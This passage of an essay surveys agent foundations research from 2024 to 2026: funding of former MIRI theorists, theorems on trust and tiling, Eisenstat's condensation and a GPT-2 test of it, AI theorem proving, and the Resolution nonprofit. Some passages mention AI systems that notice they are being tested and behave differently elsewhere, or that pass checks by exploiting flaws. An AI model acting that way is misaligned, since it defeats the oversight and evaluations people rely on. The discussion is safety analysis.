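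All this makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake in a proof. It does less to show that infra-Bayesian regret is the right quantity for a safe AI to keep low. A specialist can verify a regret bound for multi-armed bandit problems without having a view on that question. Most of the people best able to judge it learned the theory from Kosoy.

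## Theory made outside MIRI since 2024, and how anyone could check it

Kosoy had grants and a place at a university, but the researchers who left MIRI in the summer of 2024 had neither at first. Abram Demski, whose next two years are the best documented, kept working on the tiling problem. He had the Patreon page, where one supporter soon signed up for \$500 a month. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for volunteers, mentions that nobody was paying for the project.

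In 2025, Demski received grants and donations that covered research for that year and the next, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), which doesn't give the amounts. Demski's four volunteers came through AI Safety Camp, where newcomers spend a few months on an experienced researcher's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, coauthored a paper on trust for ILIAD, a conference for theoretical work on alignment. Demski planned to publish recordings of the group's weekly meetings but disliked editing them, and had put two online by January 2026.

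The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) was the closest thing the former team had to an institution. It had raised little money for the researchers themselves, and by 2026 it mainly taught. That spring, 30 people spent a month in the Czech Republic studying the hardest problems in alignment, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, AFFINE had asked for \$20,000 to pay the organizer, Mateusz Bagiński, while larger funders decided whether to contribute, and for at least \$60,000 more to keep some participants on for a year. A private funder paid for the month, but *Mateusz Bagiński*, a profile on Manifund, a site where donors support small projects, shows that the other 11 months were still unfunded shortly before the seminar.

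AFFINE's three core organizers asked for two months' pay at minimum wage to prepare the next seminar, and received \$10,000 through Manifund. Even so, at least one former MIRI researcher works at AFFINE. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the mentoring program MATS, lists Demski as AFFINE's research scientist.

Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, has had steadier support. Dovetail (2025) announced a grant from ARIA, the British agency that also funds Kosoy, and advertised for roughly four to six people to join Altair and Alfred Harwood for ten weeks and possibly stay for a year. *Research Fellowship (2025)* listed the pay as £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten weeks. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice for another round in April 2026. Ten weeks is a short time for this work, since Altair recalls in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that members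 of an AI Safety Camp project spent most of three months catching up with the field, and that the first paid fellows did much the same.

This work has produced few papers. Shallow Review's *Theory* lists ten on agent foundations, four on tiling, ten on natural abstractions and six on the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Trusting a mind you can't predict

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. If the two are the same agent at different times, trust means that the agent won't tamper with its later self, so its properties tile. A person who trusts an AI in this sense has no reason to wish it had been built differently, which is one way to state the alignment problem. An AI that trusts people lets them act, even when they want to switch it off, which is a form of corrigibility.

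In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had added the Vingean principle, which requires that the first agent be able to trust the second without predicting what it will do, because nobody can predict a smarter mind in detail. Their proof-based approach ran into Löb's theorem. According to a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski later lost interest in the approach because agents that reason with probabilities seem to allow strong enough results with less suspicious-looking tricks.

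An agent that maximizes expected utility often has good reason to distrust its later self. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $\frac{1}{2}(100)-\frac{1}{2}(10)=45$ dollars in expectation. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses \$10, so the agent refuses. If it foresees this, it will want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it will pay.

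Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays. In Dai's second version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself if outcomes depend only on its outward behavior. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behavior without it and is equally good. The proof takes a few lines, but the result establishes very little, because one calculation fixes every decision in advance and the agent never has to trust anything it can't predict.

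Dai's first version is more realistic. The agent decides what to do in each situation as it comes up, without knowing its other decisions. After an observation $o$, it takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u \mid \text{I do } a \text{ after } o\,]$$

where $u$ is its utility and the average uses the beliefs it started with. The trouble is that it can fail to coordinate with itself. Say you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. An agent like that would gain by rewriting itself, so a theorem about trust has to exclude such cases.

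The paper's strongest theorem concerns an agent that could take an action $m$ now to rewire itself so that it must take the action $b$ in some later situation.

1. Assume that the world responds only to what the agent does. Then $m$ is worth the same as an action that merely looks like $m$, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits, followed by a free choice of $b$.
2. This can't be worth more than the best pair of actions, one now and one later, in which the first involves no rewiring.
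3. Assume that the agent has faith in its later calculation. It values "whatever I work out to be best later" at least as highly as it would value the best later action if it already knew which one that was.
4. Assume also that the agent expects its usual rule to pick the later half of the best pair, and knows that it will follow the rule.
5. Then rewiring is worth no more than the best action that leaves the later self alone.

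As a chain of inequalities, with $a$ ranging over actions that involve no rewiring,

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid m]\ \le\ \max_{a,\,b}\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid a \text{ now},\ b \text{ later}]\ \le\ \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid a \text{ now}].$$

The agent never needs to know what it will do later, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, but only barely. Demski and colleagues compare step 3 to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They assume that each modification changes only one later decision and always works. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes the second assumption by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

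A larger gap is that the earlier and later agents, unlike a person and an AI, have the same utility function and starting beliefs. Whether the AI wants what the person wants is most of the problem. Demski plans to address the case of a person and an AI, as described for MATS, by modeling human science as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asking when the first should trust the second.

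Early prices in a logical induction market can be almost anything, so an agent that asks what it would have committed to at the very start is relying on beliefs it formed before it had done much thinking. Demski and colleagues explore what the agent should do instead, using a variant of the coin problem in which the coin may be biased and you first watch some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular flips, you should use them to estimate $p$, the chance of heads, and pay when $100(1-p)>10p$, or $p<10/11$. If the predictor averages over all the flips you might have seen, you should ignore the flips and pay regardless. They want an agent to treat its own thinking in the same way, using what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. But they can't yet say what counts as an observation when the agent learns something by thinking.

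### Concepts as a filing system

To apply any of this to a real system, researchers would have to recognize concepts such as "agent" and "safe" inside a mind built differently from their own. Demski's hope that they can do this rests mostly on *Condensation*, a 2025 paper by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat is still at MIRI, so the theory isn't strictly outside work, but people outside MIRI have done much of the work of explaining and testing it.

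Eisenstat's theory is about storing information so that it is easy to look up. Ordinary compression makes a file as short as possible, but you usually have to unpack all of it to read any of it. Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of Eisenstat's paper, explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the equations should go in a separate notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

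*Elementary condensation* (2026) has an example small enough to work out by hand. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two options for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Someone asks for words 1 and 2, which together contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word.

| How the information is filed | Bits fetched |
|---|---|
| Each word, complete, in its own notebook | 4 |
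| The topic in a notebook tagged 1, 2 and 3, and the rest of each word in its own notebook | 3 |
| The topic in a notebook tagged 2 and 3 only | 4 |

In the last case, word 1's own notebook must also contain the topic. The penalty is smallest when the shared concept has exactly the tags of the words it is about.

In general, let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the answers and $\Lambda_S$ the contents of the notebook with the set of tags $S$. Anyone must be able to work out $X_i$ from the notebooks tagged $i$. The cost of a set of questions $Q$ is

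$$\chi(Q)=\sum_{S\cap Q\neq\emptyset} H\big(\Lambda_S \mid \Lambda_T \text{ for all } T\supsetneq S\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to write something down. A clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every notebook that has the same tags and more, so the first needn't repeat anything in the others. The cost can never be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the information in the answers themselves. If it equals $H(X_Q)$ for every $Q$, the condensation is perfect.

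Eisenstat's main theorem is about two people who condense the same answers perfectly. For any set of tags, each person has a bundle of all their notebooks with at least those tags, and each person's bundle completely determines the other's. They may have spread the information differently among the notebooks in a bundle, but they can translate between their concepts.

In a perfect condensation, you can reconstruct each notebook from the answer to any single question on its tags. Repeated flips of one biased coin don't meet this requirement, because the shared notebook would contain the bias, which a single flip barely reveals. Some sets of answers have no condensation that comes close. Suppose two answers are independent coin flips and the third is whether they match. No two of the three share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks take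 three bits, although any two of the answers determine the third. Eisenstat has a second theorem for imperfect cases. You can nearly recover one person's concept from the other's if you also look in some neighboring notebooks, with an error that grows as the condensations get worse.

*A summary of condensation* (2026) works out how condensation relates to natural latents. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation, in which the latent goes in a notebook tagged with everything and each part of the world goes in its own notebook. This at most doubles the error. Eisenstat's theorem then implies the exact version of Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that two minds can translate between their natural latents.

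Condensation adds levels to the single summary that a natural latent provides. For example, 36 points on a page might form four clusters of the same shape, which in turn form two groups. A good condensation separates the common shape, the centers of the groups and the center of each cluster, and Eisenstat's theorem applies to each level. The guarantee is weaker than the one for natural latents, because it matches a concept only together with everything above it.

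Condensation, like the theory of natural latents, doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Demski also finds the tagging rule artificial. If the clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient system would have one compressed answer for each question and no shared concepts, unless efficiency also took storage into account. That is a serious weakness in a theory of why minds share concepts. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth is too ready to assume a single correct way of describing the world, but Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which there is one.

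### Whether theorists have enough evidence already

One commenter on Demski's review described a pattern in mathematical theories of alignment, in which someone proposes a very general framework, proves theorems using questionable assumptions, and does not address something vital, such as how much computation the framework needs. The work on trust and the work on condensation both fit this description fairly well. The question is whether theorists should fix this by thinking more or by running experiments.

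In *Agent foundations*, Altair favors more thinking over collecting more data, and describes the field as neither mathematics nor science. It differs from mathematics because Altair wants to understand real agents, while mathematicians don't need their axioms to match anything real. It differs from science because scientists collect observations to find unknown laws. With AI, Altair argues, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. Chemists need data because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter, but Altair thinks a few decades of living among agents, along with a lot of discussion among researchers, provide enough facts about agents.

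Altair takes the theory of computation as a model. Alan Turing defined computation in a 1936 paper, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and Altair doubts that he overcame any obstacle in that paper by running an experiment. Archimedes could not have written it, because he lacked the experiences that would suggest the idea of a computing machine, but Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have.

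The commenter who replied at length suspected that computation is a lucky exception. Many ideas make intuitive sense but have never had a neat definition, and nobody can know that agency is another exception until somebody defines it. The commenter also pointed out that thinking alone can't establish how far the AI systems people worry about behave like agents. People resemble the agents of theory in some ways and not in others. A theorem about updateless agents is true whatever language models are like, but it helps with safety only if somebody finds or builds a system that it describes.

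Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the universe, and the nuclear physicists who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. These examples support theory less than they seem to, because cosmologists can observe the universe through telescopes and the physicists had years of laboratory measurements.

In MATS's profile, Demski makes a better argument, that intelligence makes observations harder to generalize because an intelligent agent can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose. A drug that has worked in 10,000 patients will probably work in the next one, but an AI that has behaved well in 10,000 tests may have noticed that they were tests and behave differently elsewhere. So a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and somebody has to keep track of what that argument assumes. Engineering offers some support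 for this view. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will hold a load it has never carried, because the theory of structures is settled. But engineers settled that theory partly by loading beams until they broke, which is a reason to want both theory and experiment.

Theorists can also test their mathematics on systems that are safer than a powerful AI, such as gases and fluids. A theory of abstraction that can't pick out the temperature of a gas is wrong or incomplete. Wentworth's unproductive weeks on fluid flow were the same kind of test.

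These claims can also be checked against history. One critic pointed out that people with modern brains have existed for about 200,000 years, and that for 99.8% of that time none of them had a correct formal idea of temperature, supposedly a model natural concept. This counts against the looser claim that any intelligent mind will arrive at the natural concepts, so a mind might be clever enough to be dangerous before it has found them. It doesn't count against the translation guarantee, which applies only to minds that predict equally well, because nobody in 1600 could predict gases as well as a physicist can now.

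### Easy problems and language models

In a December 2024 postmortem of the whole alignment field, Wentworth turned the charge of irrelevance back on most of its researchers, comparing them to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that people who take on the hard problems usually can't find where to start and have nothing to show for it, while those who choose easier ones publish, find jobs and attract newcomers. He thought physicists were an exception, because they tend to see where to start as soon as they understand the hard parts.

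AFFINE's seminar somewhat supports this account. The organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on output. According to *AFFINE: a retrospective*, participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organizers told everyone to stop producing things to show. If people behave this way at a seminar with no deadlines, they probably do so even more when a grant depends on their output.

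A commenter on the postmortem attributed physicists' success instead to their ability to check a grand theory by experiment. Physicists mostly can't do this in string theory, and they are still arguing about whether to continue with it. The commenter suggested that alignment theory might also be searching under a streetlight, since a toy model leaves out the awkward details and still looks rigorous. The commenter said that Kosoy's, Wentworth's and Altair's plans seemed "entirely insensitive" to the arrival of language models trained with reinforcement learning, and that this almost certainly made them useless for the AI that companies would build. The commenter admitted to being a bit unfair.

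A researcher who works on interpreting neural networks answered that researchers need the theory for language models too. Suppose someone finds the part of a network that is active when it describes deception. The network might use that part to deceive people, or to understand characters who deceive each other. To tell the difference, a researcher needs to know what deception by the network itself would look like on the inside, which is the sort of question Wentworth is asking. The same researcher added that Wentworth doubted language models would lead to AGI and didn't want his work to depend on them. The first defense is still good, but the second is much weaker now because language models have kept improving and can prove theorems that Wentworth could not.

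The two sides also argued about Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search. Rohin Shah had predicted that the first very powerful AI systems wouldn't contain a search with a replaceable goal, because rules of thumb need much less computing power. One commenter found this ironic now that OpenAI's o-series models were solving problems by spending large amounts of computing power on reasoning. The commenter suggested that changing such a system's instructions, or the program that grades its attempts, might be enough to redirect it. Shah replied that thinking for longer is very different from having an explicit goal stored inside, and that if new instructions could redirect a superintelligence, alignment would not have been a problem after all. So language models may be easy to redirect for now without having the structure that Wentworth's plan requires.

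### What anyone has checked on a trained model

Very little of this theory has been tested on trained models. Demski's theorems about trust don't yet predict anything about them. An existing proof shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, Santiago Cifuentes at Dovetail has extended it to worlds that are partly hidden and agents that act partly at random. This work at least implies that researchers should find a world model inside a capable system.

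Condensation has had the most direct test. Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but doesn't explain how to find one. *Elementary condensation* describes an attempt to compute the score for concepts inside small language models, including GPT-2 small. Its author knew of nobody who had done this before.

The author ran 50,000 short passages through a model and extracted features from its internal activity. These came from a sparse autoencoder, which is meant to find features that are rarely active, from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and from random directions, which served as a control. The author then turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, tagged it with the word positions it correlated with, and measured how many bits the best concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

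On artificial data with seven planted concepts, each true 15% of the time, the autoencoder's concepts got 86% of the way to the ideal score. They scored best when the author counted each feature as "on" in 15% of cases, which matches the true rate. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again did better than principal components, which did better than random directions. Its best feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

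In the third test, the ranking of the methods changed. GPT-2 saw five words and then the first one again, and had to continue with the second. The shared concept was which of 50 possible words had come first, which carries about 5.6 bits. Each method could use only four yes-or-no concepts. Each of the autoencoder's concepts in effect marked whether the first word was one particular word, such as "gym" or "pen". Each is true 2% of the time, so all four together carry only about 0.6 bits. Each principal component was "on" for about a fifth of the words, so four of them could carry up to 2.9 bits. The author had expected the autoencoder to win, so the score did not simply confirm a favorite method.

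The experiment is better evidence about methods for reading networks than about whether minds share concepts. The author made about a dozen choices and admitted that not all of them were principled. One was to treat word positions as the questions that the notebooks answer. On random passages from the web, no method did more than about 0.1 bits better than storing each word separately, probably because a concept in ordinary text doesn't stay at a fixed position. Using something else, such as the parts of a sentence, might work better, but Eisenstat's theory doesn't determine which to use. This also matters for the theorem, because it guarantees agreement only between condensations that score well, and nobody has yet found one for ordinary text.

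One could test the theorem itself by comparing two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points to see whether their best concepts match. The author thought this could be fairly straightforward, but had not run the test when the results appeared in April 2026.

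## AI that proves theorems, and the new agent foundations team of 2026

MIRI's leaders expected the theory of agents to arrive too late, and in 2024 progress on it depended almost entirely on how fast a few people could think. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and several theorists from MIRI joined an organization that wants to use such systems for alignment research.

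### A year of proofs

In May an internal OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, called it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. In October OpenAI released 372 results in one day, having tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly one in ten. Among them was the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. By December mathematicians also had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, said the biggest open problem left was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy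 to solve.

Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November, the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger grids, both use the same huge set of products, but the permanent adds them all and the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant can be computed quickly, but VP ≠ VNP means that no fast method of adding and multiplying exists for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n\times n$ grid needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for large $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Since $n^k = 2^{k\log n}$, this eventually exceeds every polynomial.

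Three months earlier, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was most excited by a much weaker bound. An OpenAI model had proved that the permanent needs at least about $n^2\log\log n$ operations, which is barely more than the number of entries in the grid.

A long-running plan for separating the permanent from the determinant relied on algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. A research program may be far from its goal only because it has taken a slow route, and its members can't easily tell. This matters for the dispute because MIRI's leaders presumably judged how long the theory would take by how their own approach was going.

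Forecasts from outside a program aren't much better. William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, wrote about a new AI-found method for multiplying grids of numbers in about $n^{2.25}$ steps. He expected either a faster method or a long silence. Within weeks OpenAI proved that no method using only arithmetic is faster, a possibility Gasarch admitted he had never considered. On P versus NP, Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", while Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt one was not far off. Complexity theorists disagree this much about a problem that has had an exact statement for half a century, so nobody's estimate for a theory of agents deserves much confidence, including the one MIRI's leaders relied on.

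But every one of these problems had an exact statement before an AI system worked on it. Aaronson, trying to console Moshkovitz, wrote that everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position. Agent foundations has few such problems. One was the theorem about loose and strict natural latents. After the human proof failed, AI models proved it in about a month.

### An organization built around proofs

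Resolution is a nonprofit that aims to combine alignment theory, experiments and heavy use of AI. Seven people founded it in June 2026, including Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. It was called Sequent for its first two weeks. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, where MIRI is.

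The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that AI companies' safety work is mostly reactive, in that a company finds a bad behavior and trains it away with no principled reason to expect the fix to hold in situations it hasn't tested. Resolution wants to find such reasons, though it doesn't expect to prove that a neural network is safe. One of its aims is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method's risk of producing unsafe behavior becomes tolerably small with enough training time and data. The proof would make assumptions about training that real networks don't strictly meet, and engineers would then try to bring their methods closer to those assumptions. As with logical induction, a long-run guarantee may take effect too late to help.

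Theory now has a second use, which is to help check research done by AI systems. These systems can produce research much faster than people can judge it, so the main difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress. Experiments can filter out some bad ideas, but a method may pass a test by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test. A proof shows why a method should work and under what conditions, so it catches different mistakes. Suppose a bad idea has a one in five chance of getting past the experiments and the same chance of getting past the theory. If the two chances are independent, only one bad idea in 25 gets past both. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", though they add that their proofs will be about toy models and will always need testing as well.

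Under this argument, theorists have a job they didn't have in 2024, which is to filter out bad ideas. Even a partial theory is useful if it rules out some of them, whereas under the deadline argument a theory was useful only if somebody finished it before superintelligence arrived.

In a second announcement, Resolution reported a grant of \$108 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, plus \$52 million that depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 the same funder gave MIRI \$500,000 despite tentatively concluding that MIRI's agenda had little potential.

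The new grant doesn't reverse that conclusion. It funds a whole organization, and agent foundations is one of many research areas listed in the launch post, alongside training AI systems through debate and the mathematics of how networks learn. The announcement doesn't break down the money by research area, and part of the money will go to researchers elsewhere. Still, the team no longer has to look for money one person at a time.

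Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that an independent group can raise the alarm if a leading AI company does something dangerous. Resolution plans to publish quickly and by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. MIRI's theorists had worked under nearly the opposite policy since 2018.

### The team and its reservations

The agent foundations team at Resolution began with five people: Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Garrabrant and Demski had left MIRI in 2024, while Eisenstat had stayed. Garrabrant was lead author on the logical induction paper, Eisenstat developed condensation, and Gillen is one of the two people who found the flaw in the natural latents proof. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns later.

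Gillen lists three current projects. The first is about concepts and builds on condensation, the second is about trust and legitimacy and continues Demski's work on tiling, and the third is a search for better foundations for game theory. The team also plans to spend plenty of time exploring. Gillen wants curiosity to motivate the work alongside the danger from AI, because researchers without curiosity easily drift away from the deep confusions they will eventually have to resolve.

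That may be hard to maintain at Resolution, which describes its method as fast research with tight feedback. At the AFFINE seminar, people readily looked for something to show when they thought others expected it. Resolution tries to address this by giving each research director a lot of freedom over direction, culture and hiring.

The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen isn't sure how much this will help. One worry was that an organization devoted to automating research might make AI more capable and so shorten the time left. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will only use abilities that AI systems already have, but the team doesn't want its presence to count as an endorsement of everything else there.

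Gillen also thinks that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it or stopping the race is generally a higher priority. MIRI's leaders took a similar position in 2024, but they and Gillen disagree about whether a handful of specialists should keep working on the theory in the meantime. Gillen sees value in continuing to "chip away" at it, and because Resolution is paying, MIRI doesn't have to spend any of its own budget on it.

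### Faster theory against faster AI

The earlier illustration gave a theory that needs 20 years a chance of about 0.21 of being ready before AGI, if the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves every nine years. Now suppose AI makes theorists $s$ times as fast and also makes AI development $a$ times as fast. A theory that would have needed $T$ years takes $T/s$, the nine years shrink to $9/a$, and the chance of finishing first is

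$$P = 2^{-\frac{T}{9}\cdot\frac{a}{s}}$$

For the 20-year theory this gives the following chances.

| Speed of the theory | AI development at its old speed | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 times as fast | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Tripling the speed of the theory raises its chance from 0.21 to 0.60, but if AI development also triples in speed, the chance falls back to 0.21, because only the ratio of the two speeds matters. The top row shows theorists who get no help from AI, and their chance falls as AI development speeds up.

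METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees.

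The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on the benchmark analysis. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even at 1.4, theorists have to work 40% faster to keep the chance they had.

The acceleration could also feed on itself. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If the nine years in the formula were one year instead, work on the 20-year theory would need to go 20 times as fast to have an even chance.

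Nobody has made a comparable measurement for alignment theory. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, such as proving a stated theorem, so proving has probably sped up by far more than a factor of two, but the rest of the work may not have. Suppose half of a 20-year program goes into proofs and half into deciding what to define and what to prove. If AI did the proofs instantly but gave no help with the other half, the program would still take ten years, and a doubling in the speed of AI development would cancel the gain. If proofs were only a quarter of the work, the theory's chance would be about 0.10, which is worse than before AI could prove anything.

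A halt would stop AI development, but theorists could keep using the AI systems that already exist. At three times the old pace, the 20-year program would take less than seven years, well within the 15-year halt of the earlier example. AI that proves theorems therefore gives people who expect a halt a stronger reason to keep theorists at work than they had in 2024.

### Choosing what to prove

Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be "choosing good definitions". They say that current AI systems have less of this judgment than the best human researchers, who develop it through long experience and close mentoring.

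Training helps explain the difference. The mathematician who writes as alkjash attributes AI systems' skill at mathematics partly to training in which a computer checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, but no such check exists for definitions.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes how proving theorems with AI can go wrong even in ordinary mathematics. Someone asks an AI tool to prove an inequality, and the tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one they had in mind. A mathematician who knows what they wanted will notice, but nobody yet knows exactly what statement they want to prove when the claim is "this agent is safe".

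The most thorough case against relying on automation is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Two of its co-authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution a month later. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research that shows the next generation to be safe. It argues that the plan could end with people confidently releasing a dangerous AI, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

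They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its judges don't notice, and some of its mistakes won't look like human ones. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the error, but in alignment people may discover it only after they have released the system.

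Combining many results is a fuzzy task too. Say ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

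Proofs avoid part of this problem because a computer can check them, no matter who wrote them. But Resolution's two filters can share an error. If researchers prove a theorem about a bad definition of trust and then design an experiment to measure trust as they defined it, the proof and the experiment will both succeed. The one-in-25 figure depends on the filters failing for unrelated reasons. The founders know this objection and write that they aren't confident automation will work in time.

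Direct evidence so far comes from easier problems in the field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI systems work on ten known problems in AI models' behavior and compared them with 28 people experienced in AI safety. A benchmark or an automated audit could measure each of the ten problems, but hardly any question in agent foundations has a benchmark. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

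If the aim is to make people less confused, people also have to understand what the AI systems find. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is one example of how long that can take. On the night of its release, Moshkovitz wrote that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI and seemed like the work of someone on psychedelics. She and several colleagues then studied it for a few weeks, also with an AI model, and by the end of October she could explain the main new idea to other specialists in a two-hour talk. That is a short delay, but the work required several of the world's leading experts on the problem, and agent foundations has very few people who could do the same for a proof about trust or concepts.

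### Recruiting mathematicians

More people might soon be available to work on AI safety. The mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reported that colleagues who had been incredulous about the danger of AI a year earlier were now asking, "So what should I do now?" Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, announced in July that he was leaving to work on AI safety. He went to OpenAI.

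Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, doubted in the discussion that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and Benson-Tilsen would now add that it is more a philosophical problem, about what minds are, than a mathematical one. Benson-Tilsen had the impression that few people are willing to live with a large unanswered question for years, but didn't know why and allowed that the impression might be a delusion.

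Benson-Tilsen also guessed that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. Taken literally, that is more than 60 years of work at the average pace of those decades. By the formula above, a theory that takes 60 years has a chance of about 0.01 without help from AI. Tripling the speed of the work raises the chance to only 0.21, or to 0.05 if AI development also doubles in speed. Benson-Tilsen would rather have scientists work on making people more intelligent.

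The commenter mentioned earlier who complained that the problems are ill-defined gave an example from functional decision theory, which has a gap where it needs an account of what would follow if a function had a different output. The commenter argued that no such thing exists, and that someone has to decide which properties a substitute should have before anyone can look for one, which takes philosophy. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these questions agreed.

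Other people are trying to write down problems that do have exact statements. In *contributing to an open problems list* (July 2025), Kumar asked researchers to contribute to a collection for an alignment theory conference. Lionel Levine's September 2026 survey explains a few areas from the beginning, ends each with an open problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety, and points readers to an online collection of many more.

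His first problem comes from the tradition that MIRI started. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program named FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

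1. Let $P$ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If $P$ had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so $P$ would be true. The programs' own logic can establish this, which means that it proves $\Box P \to P$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $P$ then has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

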